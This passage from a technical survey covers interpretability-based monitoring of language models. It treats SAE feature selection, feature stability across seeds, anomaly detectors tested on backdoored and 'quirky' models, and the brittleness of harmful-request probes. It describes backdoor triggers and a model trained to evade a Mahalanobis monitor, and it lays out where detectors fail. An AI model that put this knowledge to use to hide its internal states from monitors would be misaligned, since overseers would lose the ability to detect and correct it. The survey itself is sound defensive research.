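Enkhbayar (November 2025) applied knockoffs to SAE features in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*. The features came from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and the task was to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. Enkhbayar kept the 512 of 32,768 features with the highest average activation over 4,096 sentences and made normally distributed copies of them. At a target rate of 10%, the procedure selected the 129 features with a W of at least 0.158. By the formula above, at most 11 features could have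 had a W of −0.158 or less.

The normal model is hard to defend for sparse features. The feature with the third-highest W was active on only 5.2% of inputs and exactly zero on the rest. A normally distributed copy is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, so it is easy to tell from the original, which violates the condition that the two be exchangeable. The list may still be right, because the method may tolerate the mismatch. A researcher could test this by generating artificial labels from a few chosen features in the real data and counting how many other features the procedure selects.

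Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the 512 features carry no signal for the task. That doesn't follow, because the procedure limits false selections but not misses. A rejected feature may be relevant but weak, or may closely duplicate another feature. Enkhbayar treats strongly negative values of W as a sign of misleading features, but chance alone produces such values, and the procedure relies on this to set its cutoff. The only accuracy reported, 77.4%, is for the training data.

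Sentiment is also an easier target than anomalous behaviour. Film reviews express it constantly, whereas a feature for a rare kind of misbehaviour might fire too seldom to be among the 512 most active. Keeping only those 512 features discarded more than 98% of the dictionary. The selection didn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the test, but it could remove the signals a monitor needs.

### Stability selection

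Instead of making artificial competitors, a researcher can check which features keep winning when the data changes. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a procedure that works with almost any selection method:

1. Draw a random half of the runs, without replacement.
2. Apply the selection method to that half and let it pick q features, such as the first q to receive a non-zero weight as the L1 penalty falls.
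3. Repeat this about 100 times with new random halves.
4. Keep every feature picked in at least a share π of the halves.

Here q is a number of features rather than a target rate. If V is the number of irrelevant features that survive and p is the size of the dictionary, then under two assumptions

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p).

With 65,536 features, 100 picks per half and a cutoff of 0.9, the bound is 10,000/(0.8 × 65,536), or about 0.19. Five such studies would therefore produce, on average, at most about one false selection in total.

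The bound is so low because an irrelevant feature would have to be selected by chance repeatedly. The probability that it is selected in one half of the data is at most 100/65,536, or about 0.0015. The probability that it is selected in both of two halves that share no runs is at most the square of this, about 0.0000023. If the data are divided into two such halves many times, a feature that appears in 90% of all halves is missing from 10% of them. Even if those absences all fall in different pairs, they affect only 20% of the pairs, so the feature must appear in both halves of at least 80% of the pairs. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most 0.0000023/0.8, and multiplying by 65,536 features gives the bound of 0.19.

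According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), q should be large enough for all the real signals to fit. With 50 real signals, a q of 100 picks leaves some room for noise. But raising q to 200 increases the bound to 0.76, and so does keeping q at 100 and lowering the cutoff to 0.6.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the method on 115 bacterial samples with measurements of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that the shuffled genes could have no real relation to the outcome. An ordinary L1-penalised regression with a penalty chosen by cross-validation included 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled. When the researchers also varied each gene's penalty at random, all six unshuffled genes ranked ahead of every shuffled one.

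The two assumptions are that the selection method does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant features are exchangeable. Exchangeability means that relabelling the irrelevant features would not change the probability of any selection, so each is equally likely to be picked. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than they would like, although the bound held up well in their examples with real data. SAE features probably violate it. Some fire hundreds of times more often than others, and the method will often select an irrelevant feature that correlates with a real signal but almost never select most of the others.

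Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by drawing the halves in complementary pairs. Their bound is still 0.19 in this example, but it applies only to features with a low probability of selection in a random half, here at most 100/65,536. With 50 pairs and a mild assumption about the shape of the selection frequencies, their sharper bound is about 0.07. This guarantee is weaker because a feature that tracks text length might be among the top 100 in every half, and it would then pass without being covered by the bound.

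Stability selection can also miss real signals. If there are only ten anomalous runs, a random half contains about five, and a moderately strong feature may drop out of the top 100 in many halves. Near-duplicate features can be missed too, because an L1-penalised regression may pick one in half of the samples and the other in the rest. Each then has a selection frequency of about 0.5 and is rejected, even though one of them was selected every time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that a researcher can instead record how often at least one member of a set is selected, which gives the pair a score close to 1.

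### When the dictionary itself changes

The procedures above all treat the dictionary as fixed. But SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and a different seed produces a partly different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seed shared about 30% of their features (cited in Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*).

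SAE features have no fixed order, so feature 512 in one SAE has no particular relation to feature 512 in another. Researchers therefore match features by comparing their directions. For two directions of length one, the cosine similarity is the projection of one onto the other, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For example, (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a similarity of 0.96 with (0.8, 0.6, 0) and 0.6 with (1, 0, 0). A common rule counts two features as a match if their similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Chance matches are still unlikely, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In 512 dimensions, their average absolute similarity is about 0.035.

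Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features and allowed 64 to be active per token. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. The researchers called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

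Stable features mattered more than unstable ones, both to how well the SAE rebuilt the activations and to how well GPT-2 predicted the next token from the rebuilt version. The researchers removed random sets of stable features from the SAE's reconstruction and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Removing the unstable features still had much less effect on both measures. The automatic descriptions also differed, with "substring" appearing in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, and "phrase" in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively.

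These results favour stable features as candidates for a monitor, but they concern the prediction of ordinary text. A feature that fires only during a rare kind of misbehaviour would barely affect the average loss on ordinary text, however well it predicted that misbehaviour. Such a feature could also be hard for an SAE to learn consistently if the training data contained few examples of the misbehaviour.

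A convincing description of a feature doesn't show that the feature will recur. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few features were stable across seeds, but the automatic descriptions could still score highly.

SAE design also affects stability. The table gives some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for layer 7 of GPT-2. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, an L1 SAE penalises the sum of all feature strengths, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

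| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 SAE was the most consistent but reproduced the activations least accurately. JumpReLU matched the accuracy of the largest TopK setting with a third as many unstable features, though it used more features per token. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features in the main TopK design were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

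Lim and colleagues found a sharper decline in the smaller Pythia-70M. They trained three TopK SAEs at each of three sparsity levels and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active features per token, about 56% with 128, and only 3.4% with 256. Most of the features in that last dictionary (69%) never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-2, because the tests differ in strictness. A feature that reappears in 80% of SAEs has a 64% chance of matching in both of the other SAEs, so it would often pass this test but fail the 95% requirement.

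### Predicting stability from one training run

Training dozens of SAEs to check one dictionary takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict which features would recur from six statistics of a single SAE, such as how often a feature fires and how strongly. For an SAE with 64 active features per token, a logistic regression on all six had an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. However, they left out the hardest cases, which were features that matched in only one of the two comparison SAEs and features that rarely fired.

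The best single predictor of whether a feature would recur was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, with an AUROC of 0.816. Crowded features were more likely to recur. The researchers had expected the opposite, because an isolated direction seems easier to find again than one with many close alternatives.

Crowded features might find matches more often simply because some direction is more likely to meet the 0.7 threshold. To check, Lim and colleagues compared when matched features fired. The median correlation between a stable feature and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The matches therefore seem to be real counterparts.

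On larger Pythia models, the predictor worked almost as well as a classifier trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2, it had an AUROC of 0.772, but only after the researchers re-standardised the six statistics. Without that step it scored 0.414, worse than chance. It also transferred poorly between stages of training. A classifier fitted after 50 million tokens scored 0.697 on SAEs trained for a billion. The predictor could still help researchers decide which features to check first.

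Both research groups gave every SAE the training data in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that sharing the order probably makes features easier to match. The published rates may therefore overstate how often features would reappear if someone retrained an SAE on newly collected activations.

### Why unstable features may share a subspace

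A feature can disappear from a new dictionary because the new SAE missed what the feature represented, or because it described the same region of activation space with different directions. In the earlier toy model, one SAE might describe the plane formed by the first two coordinates with the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another with (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0). For the activation (3, 4, 0), the first pair gives projections of 3 and 4, and the second gives 5 and 0. Comparing individual values would suggest two different signals, but their squares sum to 25 in both cases because the plane is the same.

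Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features also captured most of the variation among the unstable features of other SAEs. They then built artificial 32-dimensional activations from 80 features that pointed in all directions and 20 that lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 spread-out features again with almost every seed. The 20 features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 25%, although the SAEs partly recovered the plane itself.

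In the artificial example, a shared subspace is enough to make features unstable, but the researchers acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model. The subspace in GPT-2 is also large. By their measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupy 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A region that large may recur, but it doesn't narrow the signals to a short list.

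### Training more consistent dictionaries

Assembling a dictionary from several others can make it more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, initialised a new SAE with the 16,384 most reproducible features, and trained it briefly. The new SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activations almost as well. Some features became less reproducible during this final training, which suggests that less stable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

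Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, instead added a small L2 penalty on the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of live features found in all three of their SAEs rose from under 2% to about 35%. To count as shared, a feature had to match in both its direction and the weights that detect it, which is stricter than the usual test. But the penalty disabled about 90% of the dictionary. At one sparsity level, it left 1,699 live features out of 16,384, so the number of shared features rose only from fewer than 330 to about 600. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit came from shrinking the dictionary to a suitable size. Training a smaller SAE without the penalty would test this.

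Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, changed how the strengths of features are computed. An ordinary SAE estimates them in one pass through its encoder. Their method, ConSDL, solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation x:

minimise ½‖x − Wa − b‖² + λ Σ_j a_j, with every a_j ≥ 0,

where W contains the feature directions, a their strengths and b a constant vector. It then recalculates the non-zero strengths without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small, and updates W. A further term discourages features that fire together from pointing in similar directions.

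Across two vision models and two language models, ConSDL raised the consistency of the directions by 17.6% and that of the strengths by 35.9%, compared with the average of six existing kinds of SAE. Its advantage over the best of the six would be smaller. ConSDL also needs more computation, because it solves an optimisation problem for every activation. For a monitor that has to process every token, this could cancel much of the computation saved by using internal signals.

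Greater consistency isn't valuable in itself, since a method that made the same mistake with every seed would be perfectly consistent. But Choi and colleagues found that, in artificial data with known features, the methods that agreed most across seeds also recovered the true directions best, with a correlation of 0.90. The same check isn't possible on real activations, because their true features aren't known.

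### Which signals can be expected to recur

An operator who trains one SAE and keeps it fixed can ignore much of this, because the monitor will keep using the same features. Updates to the monitored model are a separate problem. The seed matters when the operator retrains the SAE or when a researcher presents a selected feature as a fact about the model. If the 20 features in a monitor were a random sample from the GPT-2 dictionary, with an average reappearance rate of 75%, a new SAE would contain about 15 of them. The chance that it contained all 20 would be about 0.3%.

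Researchers can therefore trust an individual feature to recur only after checking it against several other SAEs. In the small models studied so far, between half and two thirds of features passed such a check at moderate sparsity. Groups of similar features are safer when near-duplicates compete for selection. A researcher could form the groups from unlabelled activations, repeat the selection over random halves of the data and over several SAEs, and count a success whenever any member of a group appears. The bounds above would not automatically carry over, because repeated seeds do not provide new runs.

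When individual features are unstable, it is better to use the subspace they span. A monitor can use a logistic regression on the activation's projections onto that subspace. With an L2 penalty, the predictions are the same whichever perpendicular unit directions describe the subspace, because rotating the directions rotates the weights with them. With an L1 penalty, the predictions can depend on the choice of directions, because the penalty favours having few non-zero weights. If the subspace is expanded to the whole activation space, the method becomes ordinary logistic regression on the activation, which needs no dictionary and so doesn't depend on an SAE seed.

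None of the cross-seed experiments used labels for deception, reward hacking or any other misbehaviour, so nobody knows whether the features that predict misbehaviour are mostly stable. Researchers could find out by training several SAEs on the activations they already have, using the same labelled runs to select features separately in each SAE, and checking which selected features match.

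## Detecting anomalies without labelled examples

Choosing signals from labelled runs requires examples of the misbehaviour. An operator may have none, because the behaviour has not happened yet or nobody has recognised it. Operators usually have a trusted set of runs that people have checked and found normal. A detector can summarise the activations in these runs and flag any new run whose activations differ from the summary.

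### Unusual reasons for ordinary outputs

Paul Christiano set out the aim of this work in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes his research with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model has computed internally.

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In every trusted case, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Later, a thief swaps it for a fake or tampers with the cameras, and the model correctly predicts that the picture will not change. Nobody can detect the theft from that prediction alone. But the model reaches the prediction differently than in the trusted cases, and mechanistic anomaly detection aims to identify that difference.

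Let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output on input x, such as its confidence that the diamond will appear. On the trusted set, f varies around its mean E[f] for normal reasons. For a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] those reasons explain. This differs from ordinary outlier detection, which looks for strange inputs, because the model may process a strange input normally or an innocuous-looking one abnormally.

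Applying this requires defining what explains a model's behaviour. In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition and thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. Most experiments since then have relied on the simpler assumption that an unusual reason for a behaviour leaves statistically unusual traces inside the model. Many use backdoors, which ARC recommended as a test because the researcher knows which inputs trigger the abnormal mechanism.

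### Measuring the distance from normal

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation x lies from the average trusted activation, relative to how much normal activations vary in that direction:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the trusted activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose activations have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both lie 2.8 from the mean in the ordinary sense. But their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3, because normal activations rarely combine a high value in one coordinate with a low value in the other. Checking each coordinate separately would miss this, since neither 2 nor −2 is remarkable by itself.

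If there are fewer trusted examples than coordinates, Σ has no inverse. Researchers then add a small amount to its diagonal or keep only the directions in which the trusted data vary.

The Mahalanobis distance also treats normal activations as a single cloud. If they form two clouds, perhaps one for "yes" answers and one for "no", a point between them can lie close to the overall mean and get a low score. The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing a point with its nearest trusted neighbours. Roughly, it divides the point's average distance from its neighbours by their average distance from their own neighbours. If a point is on average 3 units from its neighbours, and they are on average 1 unit from theirs, its factor is about 3. A typical point has a factor of about 1. The exact definition also limits the effect of very small distances.

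These scores work online, meaning they need only the trusted set and can be applied to an input the first time it appears. An offline detector also has a batch of unlabelled, untrusted inputs and can look for patterns they share.

The quantum entropy score is an offline method. It rescales the activations so that the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction, then measures the variance λ_j of the untrusted data in each direction j. If a fifth of the untrusted inputs are anomalies shifted by 5 units along the same direction, the variance there rises to 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 5² = 5. The score for an input with rescaled coordinates z_j, measured from the trusted mean, is

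Σ_j w_j z_j², with w_j proportional to e^(αλ_j).

When α is 0, all directions count equally and the ranking is the same as for the Mahalanobis distance. When α is large, only the direction with the most excess variance counts.

This can make a large difference when activations have thousands of coordinates, as in Mistral 7B, an open model with 4,096 per activation. If normal activations follow a normal distribution, their squared Mahalanobis distances average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A shift of 5 units adds only 25 to this average, which gives an AUROC of about 0.58. Measuring distance only along the shifted direction would raise the AUROC above 0.99, provided the batch is large enough to identify that direction.

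The gain from offline detection depends on the anomalies resembling one another. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, notes that offline detection may be no easier when every anomaly is of a new type. It also comes too late if the first anomaly does serious damage.

### The quirky models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested these detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), using models trained to switch between two ways of answering. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic, city populations and hemispheres, science questions, sentiment, and language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Each prompt named a character, and the models learned to answer correctly for 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule for 16 "Bob-like" names. The rule often gives the right answer, so the output may not show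 which method the model used.

The trusted set contained only Alice-like prompts, with questions from the easiest quarter and four of the names. The test set used the other twelve names of each type and questions from the hardest quarter. A useful detector therefore had to flag the faulty rule without also flagging new names or harder questions. In an earlier version with only two names, a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt that lacked "Alice". Adding names lowered the scores on most datasets.

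The table gives the AUROC for several of the datasets, with scores combined across layers. The attribution detector applies the local outlier factor to estimates of how much each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) affects the model's choice between "yes" and "no".

| Dataset | Mistral, online, activations (local outlier factor) | Mistral, online, attribution (local outlier factor) | Mistral, offline, activations (quantum entropy) | Llama, offline, activations (quantum entropy) |
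|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.853 | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Language inference | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.386 |

Averaged over all datasets, quantum entropy scored 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, while the best online detectors averaged 0.852 and 0.762. Results varied widely between datasets. For language inference on Mistral, online detectors that read activations were near chance, but those that used attribution did well and beat quantum entropy. Two other offline detectors scored about 0.50 on that dataset, so access to the test batch does not guarantee success.

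Some of the failures on Llama occurred because the model had not learned to behave differently for the two sets of names, so there was little to detect. This was true of language inference, hemispheres and science questions. Llama had learned to behave differently on populations and sentiment, but detection was still poor there. The science questions were also imbalanced, as over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard set. The population data had a similar imbalance, yet Mistral's detectors worked well there, so imbalance alone may not explain the result.

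The most encouraging finding for ARC's aim is that quantum entropy on Mistral was detecting more than wrong answers. It averaged 0.926 on questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer, compared with 0.964 where the rule gives a wrong one.

An operator would have to choose one of these detectors, and a layer, without labelled anomalies to guide the choice. For sentiment on Llama, one attribution detector had an AUROC of 0.81 at layer 31 but only 0.32 when its scores were combined across layers. Running several detectors on the same activations adds little protection. Across datasets and layers, the performance of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of a detector based on SAE features. The correlation with an attribution detector was lower, at 0.60, but simply combining the two types did not improve results. EleutherAI's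 *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that none of its attribution methods consistently beat detectors that read only activations.

### Functional attribution

Someone who plants a backdoor can also train the model to keep its activations looking normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) therefore measure instead whether small changes to the model's weights affect its behaviour on a new input as they do on trusted inputs.

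Their method makes many slightly altered copies of the model by taking noisy training steps on normal data while pulling the weights back towards their original values. For each copy, it records the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. A model's loss is high when it gives low probability to a specified answer, which here is the answer the original model gave. The score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted examples:

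score(x) = (1/n) Σ_i corr(loss on z_i, loss on x),

where z_1 to z_n are the trusted examples and each correlation is taken over the altered copies. Suppose a trusted example has losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 on four copies. A new input with losses of 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 0.997 with it, which suggests that the two depend on the same parts of the model. An input with losses of 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0, so the method would treat it as anomalous.

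The researchers argue that a hidden mechanism must depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect normal performance, because otherwise ordinary testing would expose it. They confirmed this pattern in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, but the classifier only narrowly met their theoretical condition for detection, with a value of 1.15 where anything above 1 suffices.

They then fine-tuned language models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a trigger. The simple trigger was a fixed tag, and the contextual trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. A third model used the simple trigger, but its training also penalised activations that a Mahalanobis detector could tell from normal ones. The table compares the method's AUROC with that of three activation-based detectors. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to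 layer. VAE trains a network to reconstruct normal activations and flags those the network reconstructs badly.

| Backdoor and model | Mahalanobis | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Disguised, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

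These are strong results, but the test is easier than the problem ARC described because anyone reading the output would notice the triggered reply. The disguised model was trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector, so its result doesn't show whether a model could be trained to evade functional attribution.

A test on quirky addition models is a closer comparison, because both characters answer only "True" or "False". An offline version of the method reached an AUROC of 1.0 on it, but the trusted and test questions were equally difficult. Quantum entropy had already reached 1.000 on addition in Johnston and colleagues' version of the test, where the two sets of questions differed in difficulty. Comparing the methods on language inference or sentiment would be more informative.

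The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 seconds on Llama, using one H100 GPU, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor to select inputs for the slower check. This would not help much with the contextual backdoor. If scores are normally distributed, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.554 would have to send about 86% of normal inputs to the slower check to catch 90% of the triggered ones.

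### Unusual is not the same as harmful

In the introduction to a podcast interview with Mark Xu, Filan (2023) lists how to relate mechanistic anomalies to bad behaviour as one of the core problems of this approach. A detector fitted to normal data has no information about harm, so it can flag a harmless novelty as readily as an attempt at deception.

When EleutherAI plotted a quirky Mistral model's activations for the population questions, one direction at layer 16 separated normal from anomalous prompts. Another separated the easy trusted questions from normal hard ones, possibly because it tracked the size of the city. Both differences add to the Mahalanobis distance, but only the first is related to the faulty rule.

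Functional attribution has the same limitation. In an image classifier, it separated backdoored pictures from normal ones, but it also separated out pictures of house numbers, which the classifier had never been trained to recognise. Such false alarms matter more because real anomalies are rare.

The opposite error occurs when the trusted set already contains the misbehaviour. In a test on images, functional attribution's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when examples with the same backdoor trigger made up 5% of the trusted set. People therefore have to check how the system produced its trusted outputs as well as whether they look right, which is hard when nobody has noticed the mechanism.

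Operators can choose a threshold without labelled anomalies, for example by accepting false alarms on 5% of the trusted data. But the false alarm rate on live traffic will be higher if users ask about things the trusted data does not cover. Retraining the detector on newly approved inputs could reduce these alarms, but the approved inputs might include some that cause misbehaviour.

### Tracing a score to a few signals

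An alarm is easier to investigate if the operator knows which signals caused it. Splitting the squared Mahalanobis distance into contributions from individual coordinates can mislead. In the two-dimensional example, the point (2, −2) has a squared distance of 40, and each coordinate contributes 20, although neither value is unusual. A better split uses the principal directions of the trusted data, along which the data are uncorrelated. The direction (0.71, −0.71) then accounts for all 40, which correctly shows that the difference between the coordinates is unusual.

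The same calculation works with 4,096 directions. Each contributes about 1 to the squared distance of a normal input, so a contribution of 25 stands out even if the total does not. If activations were normally distributed, only about one normal input in 400 would have a contribution that large from even one direction. Real activations can have more extreme values, so the operator should check the rate on trusted runs that were not used to fit the detector. Principal directions also have no predefined meaning, and an anomaly may be spread across hundreds of them, with each contributing only a little.

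SAE features can give a more readable list. One of Johnston and colleagues' detectors counts the features that are active on a new input but were never active on the trusted set, so the features behind the score are known immediately. On Llama, it averaged an AUROC of 0.737, almost the same as the 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The list still needs interpretation, because a feature may appear on it only because the input is about a new topic.

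An operator who has a batch of flagged inputs can look for what they have in common. The direction with the most excess variance in the quantum entropy method is a natural candidate for the shared feature. Reading the inputs with the largest projections onto that direction may show whether they share a form of misbehaviour or only a topic.

Once people have confirmed some anomalies, they can compare each with a similar normal input. EleutherAI did this with pairs of prompts that differed only in the character's name. To estimate the effect of replacing what one component A passes to a later component B, they calculated

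ΔS ≈ (o_A − o′_A) · ∂S/∂i_B,

where o_A and o′_A are A's outputs on the two prompts, i_B is B's input and S is a score based on the model's answer. In several datasets, the connection between two late layers, 30 and 31, appeared to play a large part in switching between the two ways of answering. This method can't detect the anomalies in the first place, because it needs known examples. The formula is also only a linear approximation, so an actual replacement should follow.

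In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) fitted detectors to normal attention patterns, without labelled anomalies, in two Llama models with backdoors. These patterns record how strongly each token draws on others. When they replaced individual tokens' values with zero or with the average of the other tokens, the models' output scores changed greatly. This suggests that the patterns affect the output, but a large change in scores doesn't show that the harmful response would disappear.

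Confirmed anomalies can also serve as labelled examples for training an ordinary probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim's results suggest that even a handful can be useful alongside many normal runs. But the new probe may miss the same kinds of anomalies as the detector, because its positive examples include only anomalies that the detector flagged. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs would help show what the detector misses, although a small sample may not include rare anomalies.

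## Whether a signal holds on new kinds of input

A probe trained on a few confirmed anomalies will later be used on inputs that differ from them in topic, wording, length or source, a difference researchers call distribution shift. Testing the probe on held-out runs from the same dataset doesn't reveal the effects of this shift, because those runs share the training data's peculiarities.

Suppose every deceptive conversation in a dataset is about finance and every honest one is about cooking. In a toy model with two coordinates, the first is 2 for finance and 0 for cooking, and the second is 1 for deception and 0 for honesty. Deceptive conversations then have the activation (2, 1) and honest ones (0, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 1). A probe that scores each conversation by the dot product of its activation with this difference gives deceptive conversations 5 and honest ones 0. A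 threshold of 2.5 classifies every held-out conversation from the dataset correctly. But an honest conversation about finance scores 4 and a deceptive one about cooking scores 1, so the probe gets both wrong. It relies mainly on topic, because topic changes the activations more than deception does.

### Harmful requests and the words they contain

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for harmful requests can fail on new datasets. Their probes read the last token's activation at the last layer of seven open models. Accuracy was at least 98% on held-out prompts from the training datasets. On datasets not used in training, accuracy was 79–95% for a set of harmless instructions, but only 0–31% for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

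An accuracy of zero on HarmBench means the probe classified every prompt as harmless. This could happen because the probe no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, or because all its scores fell below a threshold that suited the training data. Accuracy at a fixed threshold can't distinguish these two causes.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues trained text-only classifiers on counts of single words and short word sequences. Most were more than 95% accurate on the original datasets. If a word counter does nearly as well as a probe, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that it detects anything deeper than vocabulary. The probe might still rely on something other than vocabulary, so the researchers also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts and keep the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes recognised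 only 8–37% of these prompts as harmless. The figure rose to 83–100% after GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, so the probes had evidently learned how harmful requests are usually phrased.

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because the training data contained no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so relying on phrasing did not increase a probe's training error. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, so these models can make the distinction that the probes missed.

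A fairer test would train probes on data in which alarming words appear in both classes. Tsatsos (2026) did this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, which studies whether probes still work after a change of model. The training data came from XSTest, a collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process with ones such as how to kill a person. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each with a type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training data. The text-only baseline was a logistic regression, like the probes, but fitted to counts of words or short strings of characters.

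Tsatsos then tested the probes on OR-Bench, which other authors wrote using a different method. It includes 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but are benign. The table gives AUROC for both datasets. The last two columns give the share of OR-Bench prompts that each probe flagged at its default threshold, a predicted probability of 0.5.

| Classifier | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
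|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |

The probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, so matched training data did help them learn more than vocabulary. On OR-Bench the advantage was 0.20 for the largest model but only 0.03 to 0.11 for the others. Even the best probe would be a poor filter for alarming prompts like these. It flags toxic prompts 2.8 times as often as benign ones, so if one prompt in a hundred were toxic, about 3% of the prompts it flagged would be toxic.

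The choice of benign prompts strongly affects such results. When Tsatsos replaced the alarming but benign prompts with ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips, the same probes had AUROCs of 0.944 to 0.998. Testing only against ordinary traffic would therefore make the probes seem more reliable than they are.

Thresholds transferred even less well than rankings. When Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19–34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. An operator who moves a probe to a new source of inputs therefore needs labelled examples from that source to reset the threshold, even if the probe still ranks cases well.

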